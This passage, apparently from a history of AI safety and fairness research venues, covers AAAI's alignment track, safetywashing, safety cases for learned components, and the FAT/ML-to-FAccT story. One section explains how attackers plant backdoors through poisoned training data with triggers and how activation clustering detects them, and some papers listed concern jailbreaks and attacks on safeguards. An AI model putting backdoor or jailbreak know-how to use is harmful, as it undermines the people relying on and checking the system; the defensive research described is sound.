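Later organisers named the subject more openly. NIPS hosted a workshop called Aligned AI in 2017, and ICLR hosted SafeML in 2019. SafeML's full title includes the terms specification, robustness and assurance, which refer roughly to whether a system has the right objective, whether it keeps to that objective under difficult conditions, and whether people can check and correct it. By 2022 NeurIPS had an ML Safety Workshop. Authors no longer had to present safety work as reliability engineering, but people who disliked the subject could also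 recognise it and avoid it.

Workshops are now so common that a single one is weak evidence about the field. AAAI held 49 at its 2025 conference. One of them, the AI Governance workshop, ran for a day in Philadelphia with talks, posters and a panel, and its organisers allowed one month between the submission deadline and the decisions. The SoLaR workshop at NeurIPS covers both safety and ethics, which have separate conferences elsewhere. Its *List of accepted papers* includes a paper on jailbreaking models through images and another on safe AI in many languages, as well as invited talks on law and on culture.

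FAR.AI, a non-profit that does its own safety research, runs invitation-only Alignment Workshops. It has held them just before a large conference, in the same city: in New Orleans before NeurIPS in 2023, in Vienna before ICML in 2024 and in Singapore before ICLR in 2025. It also announced one for Seoul, the host city of ICML in 2026.

This is closer to the Puerto Rico conference than to an ordinary workshop. The organisers choose people rather than papers, so they can invite a well-known researcher who has never written about safety and would not think of submitting anything. That researcher only has to arrive a day or two early for the main conference. The disadvantage is that an outsider with a good paper cannot submit it. People also cannot tell from a guest list what standard of work the organisers want, as they could from a list of accepted papers. FAR.AI partly makes up for this by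 posting talks online.

FAR.AI's researchers also use the open route. Its head, Adam Gleave, co-authored two papers in AAAI's 2025 alignment track, one on whether Go programs can withstand adversaries and the other on poisoned training data. He also co-authored a paper in the 2026 track on attacks against language models' safeguards.

### The AAAI track on alignment

A special track is part of the main conference but has its own call for papers and review criteria. AAAI held its first special track on safety in 2023. The chairs, from MIT, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon, gave it an engineering focus. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* warns of "catastrophic failures", but lists topics such as safe control, anomaly detection and mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour. AAAI added "Responsible" to the track's name in 2024 and replaced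 the track with one on AI alignment in 2025.

The call for the 2026 track, from AAAI (2025), has eight topics:

- *Value alignment:* how to model the preferences of many different people and get a system to respect them
- *Oversight and control:* how to supervise increasingly capable systems
- *Robustness and security:* how to build systems that cope with new situations and deliberate misuse
- *Interpretability:* how to explain what goes on inside a model
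- *Governance:* which policies would spread the benefits widely and the risks fairly
- *Superintelligence:* how to control systems that surpass people in some respects
- *Evaluation:* how to tell whether a model is safe or an alignment technique works
- *Participation:* how the people affected can help choose the values

AAAI was asking for papers on how to prevent a loss of control, seventeen years after its own panel had suggested reassuring the public that such a loss was unlikely.

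Reviewers judge a paper by four criteria. It must address a problem central to building safe systems aligned with human values, engage with earlier work on alignment, offer a new method or analysis, and include an evaluation good enough to show that the approach helps to achieve or understand alignment. The requirement to engage with earlier work would have been hard to apply in 2005, when there was hardly any. It also favours people already in the field, because a newcomer from philosophy or control theory may have solved a problem without knowing what alignment researchers call it.

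The last criterion favours experiments and proofs, but the track occasionally accepts other kinds of paper, such as "Towards a Theory of AI Personhood" in 2025 and one on realist and pluralist conceptions of intelligence in 2026. The proceedings also include a paper, co-written by Stuart Russell, that models the shutdown problem as a mathematical game about an off switch in which the players can't see everything.

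### Is it on an equal footing?

AAAI wants the track to establish alignment problems as research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". It has made considerable formal progress towards this. Submissions follow the same procedure as those in the main track, and accepted papers appear in the same archival proceedings. The 2025 alignment issue runs to 586 pages (AAAI, 2025). The track is much better than a workshop for doctoral students who need papers that a hiring committee will count.

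The alignment track's acceptance rate can only be estimated roughly. According to the opening slides from AAAI (2026), the conference as a whole received 30,948 submissions and the main track accepted about 17.5%, but the slides include no separate figure for alignment. The highest paper number among the alignment talks is 752. If the numbers started at 1, authors registered at least 752 papers and AAAI published 106, or at most 14%. Some of the 752 were probably withdrawn or never completed, so a comparable rate for the main track should also count every submission. According to the preface to the proceedings (AAAI, 2026), the main track received nearly 29,000 submissions, of which roughly 23,000 remained after compliance checks. If the 17.5% refers to those 23,000, AAAI accepted about 4,000 main-track papers, which is also 14% of everything submitted to that track. The alignment track therefore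 seems about as selective as the main one, though both estimates rest on guesses about how AAAI counts.

The track is small, however, with perhaps one paper for every 40 in the main track. It grew from 66 papers to 106 between 2025 and 2026, while the number of papers under review in the main track almost doubled. About half of the 2026 papers got a talk, all in the same room. None of the conference's seven outstanding paper awards went to the alignment track. Alignment papers could easily have missed the five general awards by chance, but the other two were reserved for the track on AI for social impact, and the slides list no such award for alignment.

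A separate track may keep safety research from gaining equal standing. It guarantees reviewers who know the subject, which machine ethics never had, but it also lets other researchers skip the safety sessions. AAAI does not transfer papers between the tracks, so an author whose paper would fit either one has to guess which reviewers will like it better.

The track will continue at the 2027 conference in Montréal, where alignment is one of three technical tracks (AAAI, 2026). Papers were due in August 2026, and authors will receive decisions by 30 November. AAAI has replaced "superintelligence" in the list of topics with "recursive self-improvement and automated AI research", which includes the question of how to oversee systems that do safety research themselves. In 2009, AAAI's panel doubted the prospect of an intelligence explosion, which would start with this kind of self-improvement.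 AAAI now treats such self-improvement as a technical subject with its own keyword. It has also added topics on how people and AI systems affect each other and on the combined effects of many systems on society.

The 2027 call adds a fifth criterion, under which reviewers consider whether a paper contributes a rigorous measurement, study, dataset, benchmark or tool that others can build on. Reviewers will presumably not expect every paper to meet it, but it is an explicit request for empirical work. It comes closer than anything else the organisers of these venues have written to telling authors which methods to use.

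Hadfield-Menell, who helped run the Barcelona workshop in 2016, chaired the track for 2026 with Lindsay Sanneman and Sarath Sreedharan, and is chairing it again for 2027 with Mitchell Gordon. In that sense the track grew out of the workshops, but it also replaced a track that AAAI set up for robotics and control engineers. Some of their work carried over, and the 2025 volume has several papers on proving that a neural network stays within given limits.

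### The NeurIPS impact statement

Workshops and tracks reach only the people who choose them. In 2020 NeurIPS tried to reach all its authors by requiring a statement about the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Those whose work was purely theoretical could say that this did not apply to them.

The separate statement was compulsory for only one year. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist, which asks about limitations and reproducibility as well as harmful effects on society. Authors can answer "no" or "not applicable" and explain why. Reviewers can refer a paper to a separate group for ethics review.

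Neither rule gives authors much reason to change their research. They write the statement when the work is finished, and they lose nothing by admitting that a method could be misused. The checklist requires even less, though reviewers can verify it more easily. Perhaps its main effect is on habits, since thousands of people who would never attend a safety workshop now have to consider the question once a year. A track like AAAI's takes the opposite approach, requiring nothing of most authors but rewarding those who take up the subject.

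### Safetywashing

Once safety work brings grants and publications, people have a reason to label ordinary work on AI capabilities as safety work. Critics call this practice safetywashing, after greenwashing.

The most systematic evidence is about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues combined the results of each of a range of language models on general tests into a single capability score. They found that the models' results on many safety benchmarks closely followed that score.

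An invented example shows why this is a problem. Four models of increasing size take two safety tests.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 |
| Safety test A | 42 | 54 | 71 | 83 |
| Safety test B | 61 | 48 | 60 | 52 |

A company that trains a fifth, larger model without doing any safety work can expect a record score on test A, and can announce it as progress in safety. It can't expect a record on test B without working on what that test measures.

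The lists of accepted papers offer rougher evidence. Judging by titles alone, several of the papers would fit in any session on language models. AAAI's 2026 alignment track includes MegaCoin, which improves how models perceive colour, and EssayBench, which tests how well they write essays in Chinese. The *Accepted Papers* (2026) of the Trustworthy Agentic AI workshop, held at the same conference, include a framework for governing agents while they run, but also a method for extracting information from documents.

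Not all of this is opportunism. "Alignment" has other meanings in AI research, such as matching an image with its caption. One paper in the 2026 track proposes a "Shape-Realism Alignment Metric" for three-dimensional shapes, which may simply follow the usual use of the word in that field. The safety sense is also widening. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a set of NeurIPS slides based on a review of more than 400 papers, extends it to helping people understand and adapt to AI. That definition seems to cover any research on how people use AI.

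A defender can also reply that capability and safety overlap. A cleaning robot that can tell a phone from a sweet wrapper is both more useful and less likely to throw out the phone. Amodei and colleagues promoted safety research this way in 2016, writing that understanding the safety problems would help the field build more useful systems. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If a company would make the improvement anyway to sell more robots, a safety grant or a place in a safety track adds nothing. Ren and colleagues therefore wanted safety research to aim at goals that can be empirically separated from general capability.

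That rule is too strict for deciding what counts as a safety problem. Larger models may get better at working out what people want, so a test of this would look like test A, but a model that knows what people want may still not do it. The rule makes more sense as a request that authors report a general capability score next to every safety result, so readers can see how much of the gain remains after accounting for general capability. AAAI's reviewers must consider whether a paper's problem is central to alignment, but the 2026 and 2027 criteria don't include that comparison.

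## The safety engineering workshops WAISE, SafeAI and AISafety

Engineers who certify aircraft, cars and industrial plant were working on computer safety long before most AI researchers took an interest. A committee of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems founded SAFECOMP, one of the engineers' conferences, in 1979, according to SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018). In 2018 and 2019, safety engineers and AI researchers started three workshops together and invited people who worried about superintelligent machines. The engineers' research was technical from the start, so the question here is whether the workshops connected it to longer-term worries about superintelligence.

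### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An engineer might start with the claim that a train will stop before a red signal, break it into smaller claims about the sensor, the software and the brakes, and support each one with a test or a calculation. An assessor who doubts the conclusion can then look for the weakest piece of evidence.

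Engineers write a specification of what ordinary software must do and check the code against it. They can't test every input, but they can see from the code which inputs the program treats alike. If the program applies the brakes above 100 km/h, they can test it just below and just above that speed.

Neither step works well for a program that has learned to recognise pedestrians. Nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, which is why engineers use machine learning. The training pictures have to serve as the specification, and they are never complete. Engineers also can't tell from the numbers inside a neural network which pictures it treats alike. A greyscale picture of 752 by 480 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has 256^360,960 possible versions, a number with about 869,000 digits. A network could pass a million tests and still fail on a picture that looks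 to a person much like one it passed.

The established safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions. But a pedestrian detector can work exactly as designed and still miss someone. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of failure but leaves each company to work out what evidence is enough.

### A pedestrian detector in a simulator

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, present a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that they built for a simulator. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of evidence, from a description of the system to test logs. The main parts of the argument are:

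- *Setting.* The claim covers only a single-lane country road on a clear day, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.
- *Hazards.* SMIRK might miss a pedestrian or brake for something else. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Needless braking can also kill, and the driver can do nothing about it.
- *Requirements.* If the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, the detector must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. Within 50 metres, it may miss no more than 7%.
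- *Data.* The team simulated 4,928 scenes with eight human figures. It trained the detector on three of them, all adults, and kept three others, including a child, for the final check.
- *Safeguards.* A second network rejects pictures that don't resemble the training data, and a set of rules rejects absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.

Another requirement shows why accuracy on single pictures isn't enough. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive pictures, the detector may miss the pedestrian in at most one. Suppose it misses 7% of single pictures, which is just within the limit. If the misses are independent of each other, the share of sequences that pass is

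0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 96%

If the detector instead misses the same people every time, only 93% of the sequences pass. It fails the requirement in both cases.

A good safety case also makes its gaps easy to find. All the children in the simulator's catalogue are boys and all the road workers are men, so the safety case has no evidence about girls or female road workers. Borg and colleagues claim that their evidence is sufficient for this narrow setting, but warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also found that even such a limited system needed a large safety case.

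### Three workshops, largely the same organisers

| Workshop | Host conference | First meeting | Latest meeting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAISE | SAFECOMP | Västerås, Sweden, September 2018 | Valencia, 2026 |
| SafeAI | AAAI | Honolulu, January 2019 | 2023 |
| AISafety | IJCAI | Macao, August 2019 | Jeju, South Korea, August 2024 |

Huáscar Espinoza of CEA LIST, a French research institute, helped to start all three workshops. He organised WAISE, the workshop on AI safety engineering, with Orlando Avila-García of the technology company Atos, Rob Alexander of York and Andreas Theodorou of Bath. Alexander advertised it on a mailing list for safety engineers (Alexander, 2018, *Call for Papers*).

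The steering committee was more mixed. CPS-VO's *WAISE 2018*, a copy of the call on a website for engineers, lists Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, alongside Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy, who had both warned about superintelligent machines. The organisers wanted to combine philosophy and theory with engineering. Their long list of topics includes certification, the trolley problem and all five problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so the engineers were already using the machine learning researchers' terms.

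For SafeAI, Espinoza joined Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER in Cambridge. In SafeAI's *Call for Contributions*, they ask for work on standards and certification, but also on corrigibility and artificial general intelligence. All four edited the proceedings of the first AISafety workshop, held seven months later, according to dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*. John McDermid of York and two co-authors wrote that workshop's invited paper, on safety assurance for autonomous systems.

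WAISE is the only one of the three that is clearly still running. It held its eighth meeting in Stockholm in September 2025, and SAFECOMP includes the ninth in its 2026 programme. SafeAI seems to have stopped after 2023, and its website, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still shows deadlines from late 2022. AISafety merged its programme with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning in 2023. In 2024 it received only 11 submissions and accepted 8, according to Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*. IJCAI's workshop lists for Montréal in 2025 and Bremen in 2026 do not include it, though the Bremen list has several other workshops on safety, including a new one on robots and other physical systems.

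AAAI began its own special track on safety in 2023, and competition from it may explain part of this. WAISE faces no such competition at SAFECOMP, and its papers appear in a Springer volume with those of the other SAFECOMP workshops.

### SafeAI 2019

The first SafeAI workshop took place on 27 January 2019. CSER, which describes itself as a co-organiser, puts the number of papers at 22 (*SafeAI Workshop*, 2019). The table sorts the papers by title, using the full programme CSER also published.

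| Subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and robots | 5 | Predicting crashes; planning a robot's movements near people |
| Attacks and data security | 5 | Finding backdoors; a printed patch that fools object detectors |
| Problems from the alignment literature | 5 | Negative side effects; safe interruption; why an AGI should not have a utility function |
| Other | 7 | Requirements for machine learning; international standards; addictive behaviour in learning agents |

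This is a broad programme for one day. The organisers also assigned discussants to the papers, so at least some participants had to read work from outside their own specialty. The candidates for the best paper award were equally varied, and included a paper on requirements by Alec Banks and Rob Ashmore, Peter Eckersley's argument against utility functions, and a survey of the characteristics of AI systems that matter for safety. Two of the four organisers, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo, co-wrote the survey, which suggests that the community was small.

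A team from IBM won the prize for a paper on backdoors, which the safety case for SMIRK does not cover. ISO 21448 explicitly excludes deliberate attacks, so Borg and colleagues gave security a low priority.

### Finding a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. The attacker might put stickers on pictures of stop signs, label the pictures as speed limit signs, and add them to the training set. The trained network recognises ordinary signs correctly, so it passes the usual tests, but it classifies any stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit sign.

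Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for the doctored pictures inside the network. It gives a real speed limit sign and a doctored stop sign the same label, but for different reasons. In the first case it has recognised a speed limit sign, and in the second a stop sign plus a sticker. The difference should show up in the network's activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce for each picture. The method has five steps:

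1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training picture through it and record the activations in the last layer before the output.
3. Take all the pictures that received one label, and compress the activations of each to ten numbers.
4. Divide these pictures into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each point in the group whose average is nearest.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

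The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. The most reliable check was to remove a cluster, train a new network without it, and use that network to classify the removed pictures. In a test with handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues labelled some doctored nines as zeros. When they removed the cluster of doctored nines, the new network classified 90% of the removed pictures as nines and 1% as zeros. When they removed a cluster of clean zeros instead, the new network classified 96% of them as zeros.

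A cheaper check is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, it is

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to the other points in the same cluster and *b* is the average distance to the points in the other cluster. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, the score is 0.6, and the clusters are far apart. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 4.4, it is only 0.09. The score for a whole label is the average over its points, and a high one suggests poison.

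With 10% of the digits poisoned, clustering the activations separated doctored from clean pictures with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pictures was only 58.6% accurate, so the distinguishing information was in the activations. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". It also worked when one label covered several kinds of sign. Giving the doctored digits their correct labels and continuing the training then repaired the network. This took 14 passes through those examples, compared with 80 passes through all the data when starting again.

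The silhouette score worked less well. For one group of traffic signs, it was 0.09 whether or not the data was poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that the score could not separate clean pictures from ones with a trigger, but those backdoors arose in normal training rather than being planted, and the test did not include the more reliable check. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a more direct problem, which is that doctored and clean examples are hard to tell apart inside the network when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. Chen and colleagues had expected attackers to look for a way around the method, though they saw no obvious one.

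The preprint is dated a week after the workshop's submission deadline, so the research was largely done before the organisers could influence it. The call for papers may have encouraged the team to present a security result as a safety result. Researchers on long-term risk also worry about models that pass every test and then misbehave on a rare signal, but Chen and colleagues cite none of those researchers' work on alignment.

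### Did the two groups work together?

They organised workshops together. SafeAI added McDermid, the York safety engineer, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute as organisers for 2020. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues told participants in their opening slides, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2020), that the community had to be "voraciously interdisciplinary". They also conceded that any paper there could be harshly criticised for missing an important issue.

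The papers were less mixed than the committees. Of the 17 papers at the first WAISE, listed in dblp's *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018*, seven have vehicles or aircraft in their titles, and only two are about AGI or the nature of human values. One paper is about how the different mindsets of AI researchers and safety engineers affect self-driving cars. At SafeAI 2019, five of the 22 papers were on problems from the alignment literature, which is a higher share. None of the eight titles at AISafety 2024 suggests such a subject. Titles are rough evidence, and these are three different workshops, but the programmes brought the groups together less than the organisers had promised in their calls.

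Joint authorship would be stronger evidence, but there is little of it. The closest example is Yampolskiy, who wrote with Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir, specialists in attacks on learning systems, for both WAISE 2018 and SafeAI 2019. CPS-VO's *SafeAI 2023* still lists Russell and Yampolskiy on the programme committee, but Pedroza and colleagues name neither among the reviewers they thank a year later. Both 2024 keynotes were close to industrial practice, and one was about certifying AI for aircraft.

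The engineers' method probably made it difficult for them to collaborate with researchers on long-term risk. Borg and colleagues could argue that SMIRK was safe because they had first excluded night, rain and a second pedestrian from its operating conditions. The researchers on long-term risk worried about systems that could do almost anything, and nobody can list the conditions to exclude for such systems. These researchers also had no actual system to certify.

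Engineers found it easier to work on moral questions. At the first WAISE, John Bragg and Ibrahim Habli wrote about what counts as acceptably safe for reinforcement learning, and they also contributed to a paper on who is morally responsible for what autonomous systems do. Habli has since turned to more general systems. SAFECOMP's *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program* for 2026 lists a paper by him and three co-authors on the safety of large language models in cars.

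## From the FAT/ML workshop to the FAccT conference

On 12 December 2014, three weeks before the Puerto Rico conference, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised a one-day workshop at NIPS in Montréal on harm that ordinary software might already be doing, for example when it helps a company decide whom to hire. The workshop was called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML, and it grew into the ACM conference FAccT. FAT/ML was largely technical from the start, whereas the machine ethics symposium of 2005 had consisted mostly of philosophical papers. FAccT later made more room for lawyers, social scientists and activists.

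### The 2014 workshop

The call for NeurIPS's workshop *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* opens with the 90-day review of big data that President Obama had ordered at the beginning of the year. The resulting report warned that decisions based on data could discriminate even if nobody intended it, and that an "impenetrable set of algorithms" threatened people's autonomy. It recommended more technical expertise to stop discrimination.

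The organisers turned these concerns into questions for machine learning researchers. How can a program classify people accurately without discriminatory bias, and which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful? Will a classifier stay accurate once the public knows which signal it relies on? How can someone test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy? "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned concerns about accidents into research questions in much the same way a year and a half later. The organisers also planned to evaluate solutions that others had already proposed, so the research had begun before their workshop.

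The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who was planning a book on these problems, described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe. Michael Tschantz reported an experiment that he and Anupam Datta had run with fake web users. The "men" saw far more adverts for highly paid jobs than the "women", although the two groups were otherwise identical. The adverts were mostly for career coaching, so the advertisers may have thought that men were more willing to pay for it.

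Sorelle Friedler explained that hiding an applicant's race from a program that sorts CVs isn't enough, because the program may still have the applicant's postcode, which often goes together with race. She and her co-authors suggested ranking people within their own group and using only that rank. If a mathematics department had ten places and wanted 40% of them to go to women, it would admit the top four women and the top six men, regardless of how the women's raw scores compared with the men's. O'Neil pointed out that this is essentially affirmative action, which she supported.

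Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that could prove an official had applied the same algorithm to everyone. The records would expose a judge who used different rules for different people, but not a rule that was itself unfair. David Robinson and Harlan Yu talked about their work with civil rights groups and policymakers in Washington, so the workshop was never only for computer scientists.

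### An independent conference

In February 2018 the community held its own conference, then called FAT*, at New York University's law school. The organisers expected over 450 people, according to a press release from FAccT (2018). A committee of 46 researchers had chosen 17 papers and 6 tutorials.

The committee gave two best paper awards, both of which required a strong technical contribution. A purely legal paper could not have won either, although a law professor, Deborah Hellman, gave one of the keynotes. Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson won the first award for working out how much accuracy a classifier loses when it also has to be fair. The second, for technical work with an interdisciplinary side, went to Alexandra Chouldechova and three co-authors for a study of a program that helps staff screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Friedler, who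 co-chaired the programme committee, said she hoped to encourage more work of this kind, which combined statistics with social context.

The conference joined the ACM in 2019, when it met in Atlanta. FAccT lists eight tracks for that year, only one of them for law, policy and critical analysis. The conference took its present name immediately after the 2020 meeting in Barcelona.

### Fairness definitions that conflict

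The organisers of the 2014 workshop had asked for meaningful formal definitions of fairness. Chouldechova, then a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that some of the most natural ones usually cannot hold together. She was writing about programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Suppose such a program labels every defendant as high or low risk. Four quantities describe how it treats a group:

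- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the program had labelled low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the program had labelled high risk.

Chouldechova's formula connects them:

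FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

It follows from the definitions. The program correctly labels a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group as high risk. For each of these correct labels, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group wrongly labeled high risk. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

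Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 defendants differ only in their base rates of reoffending, which are 0.5 and 0.3. In both groups, 70% of the high-risk labels are right (PPV = 0.7), and the program misses 35% of the people who reoffend (FNR = 0.35).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk, and reoffend | 325 | 195 |
| Labelled high risk, but do not reoffend | 139 | 84 |
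| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 139 / 500 ≈ 28% | 84 / 700 ≈ 12% |

Among defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a high-risk label. The program's manufacturer could reply that the label means the same thing in both groups, since it is right 70% of the time in each. Both claims are accurate, and the disagreement is over which measure matters.

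The manufacturer could try to lower group A's false positive rate to 12%. If the high-risk label were still right 70% of the time, the program would miss about 72% of the people in group A who reoffend, compared with 35% in group B. If it still missed 35% in both groups, its high-risk labels would have to be right about 84% of the time in group A, so the same label would indicate a higher chance of reoffending for a defendant in group A than for one in group B. Friedler's method of ranking people within their own group adds another definition of fairness, because it would give the label to the same share of each group. The program now gives it to 46% of group A and 28% of group B.

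The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the algorithm never produces a false positive. A better algorithm can make the gap smaller, but no realistic one will close it. Someone therefore has to decide, without help from the algebra, which kind of equality to give up. If a judge jails people labelled high-risk, false positives seem the more serious mistake. If the label gets a defendant a place on a drug treatment programme, false negatives may be worse.

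The formula also takes the base rates as given. Courts record arrests and convictions, which are not the same as crimes. Suppose that 40% of both groups reoffend, but the police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The records would show base rates of 30% and 20%, and a statistician who relied on them would mistake a difference in policing for a difference in behaviour. To discover this, the statistician would need someone who studies the police, so a technical result gave the conference a good reason to look beyond technical work.

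### Law, social science and criticism

For the 2020 meeting, the organisers added a track for the social sciences and humanities and another for law. Shin (2020), who had attended every year since 2018, describes the change in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* as a move away from a pure computer science view. Papers in the new tracks included a study of why companies' ethics programmes often achieve little, and a proposal that researchers adopt anthropologists' practice of "studying up", or studying the people who hold power.

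Kristian Lum presented an audit of a program that courts in San Francisco used before trial. She found that it recommended closer supervision for people the police had booked on charges that were later dropped or ended in an acquittal. Comparing error rates alone could not reveal this problem, because it comes from the charges the police enter.

The organisers also introduced CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency), an idea they took from a 2018 NeurIPS workshop on bad habits in machine learning research. FAccT now describes CRAFT as a way to reach journalists, artists, teachers and campaigners. In one session, speakers from research institutes, campaign groups and a trade union federation discussed digital trade as a threat to AI oversight.

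In 2014 the organisers asked how to make an accurate classifier fair, which assumes that somebody should build it. By 2020 the discussion had moved far enough that speakers at a CRAFT session in Barcelona, "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy", discussed when engineers and academics should refuse.

Getting these groups to understand each other was harder. Shin joined a tutorial where small groups compared papers from different disciplines, including a computer science paper on racial bias in online comments and a social science paper on how a minority uses certain words. Shin concluded that the computer scientists had made sweeping and inaccurate claims because they didn't know the subject. But the main talks lasted only eight minutes each, and lawyers in the audience probably learned little from the ones with slides full of equations.

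### Four years of papers

Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, examined what the conference had published between 2018 and 2021. They combined four methods.

| Method | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and classifying papers | 224 papers, 186 of them full-length | 69% dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency and 26% with accountability |
| Topic model, which groups words that often occur together | The text of the archival papers | Fairness and machine learning dominated every year, while law, social science and ethics grew |
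| Citation network | The papers, those they cite and those that cite them | Research on fairness was mostly research on fairness in machine learning |
| Survey | 60 replies from 918 authors, reviewers and organisers | People valued the contact with other disciplines but worried about peer review and industry |

Laufer and colleagues classed 61% of the papers as science or engineering and 30% as humanities, social science or arts, with 11% in philosophy and 10% in law. A paper could belong to more than one category. The conference was thus still mainly technical in its first four years, despite the new tracks.

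Most of the papers on fairness compared outcomes between social groups, as Chouldechova's formula does. Few examined whether the procedure behind those outcomes was fair. The papers on accountability mainly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, and contained little about regulation or how to enforce it. Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 14 used the same set of American income records and 13 used COMPAS, which contains records about defendants. Only 23 of the 224 papers collected original data. Familiar datasets make it easy to compare methods, but a method that works on old income records may not work in a hospital.

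Survey respondents gave the conference an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how the reviewers' varied backgrounds had affected the quality of review. Several respondents wanted a separate pool of reviewers for each discipline. One objected that this would create silos in which only lawyers judged lawyers. AAAI's alignment track could have the same drawback.

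Respondents thought new algorithms had considerable intellectual merit but rated them lower on social impact and future priority. They rated philosophy, history and culture low on all three. Laufer and colleagues suggest that people may think philosophers have better places to publish, which fits the incentives philosophers face.

Some of the written answers were hostile. One respondent had heard people speak of engineers "with true disdain", and another complained that the community now did nothing but criticise. Others thought researchers at FAccT were too quick to propose technical improvements to systems that perhaps should not exist. Another worry was that the conference draws researchers who care about values away from mainstream computer science meetings, leaving those meetings unchanged.

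These answers are weak evidence about the community as a whole, since only 6.5% of the people contacted replied. No one who described their politics chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The mailing list also left out authors whose papers the conference had rejected, and they could have said the most about what its reviewers discouraged. The classification of the papers is more reliable because it doesn't depend on who answered the survey.

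The topic model shows that the mix of papers changed, but it is still unclear how much the 2020 tracks changed anyone's research. Legal scholars were already writing about algorithms, and many may have brought work to FAccT that they would otherwise have sent to a law review.

### The charge of corporate capture

FAccT published several papers criticizing the conference itself in 2022. Gansky and Mcdonald (2022) argue in *CounterFAccTual* that the conference undermines its own principles. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) reviewed papers from FAccT and AIES in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* and found that they tended to discuss harm in the abstract.

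Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) made the most pointed attack in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. They use "capture" to mean that technology companies have so much influence that the conference ends up serving them. Companies pay for much of the meeting and employ many of its organisers. In return, according to Young and colleagues, the companies get a reputation for caring about ethics and seldom have to face the people their products harm.

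They draw on the history of medicine. Tobacco companies funded respectable research into other causes of cancer, such as heredity, and their lawyers then cited it to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. This did not require anyone to falsify results. Later reviews found that drug trials funded by a manufacturer were more likely to favour its product, even when their methods were sound.

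Their main example from FAccT is a 2021 paper by Christo Wilson and colleagues about Pymetrics, a company that sells a program for screening job applicants. Applicants play games similar to parts of an IQ test, and the program scores how closely each applicant resembles an employer's successful staff. Wilson's university team audited the program for discrimination. Pymetrics paid the team and set the scope of the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors, including the company's chief executive, worked for Pymetrics. Wilson was also on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper.

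The audit used the four-fifths rule, a guideline from American employment law. Under this rule, an employer should select people from each group at a rate at least 80% as high as that of the group with the highest rate. If the program recommends 50% of the men, it should recommend at least 40% of the women. The program passed, but the test is narrow, since an employer who chose people at random would normally pass too. Young and colleagues complain that the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness without question.

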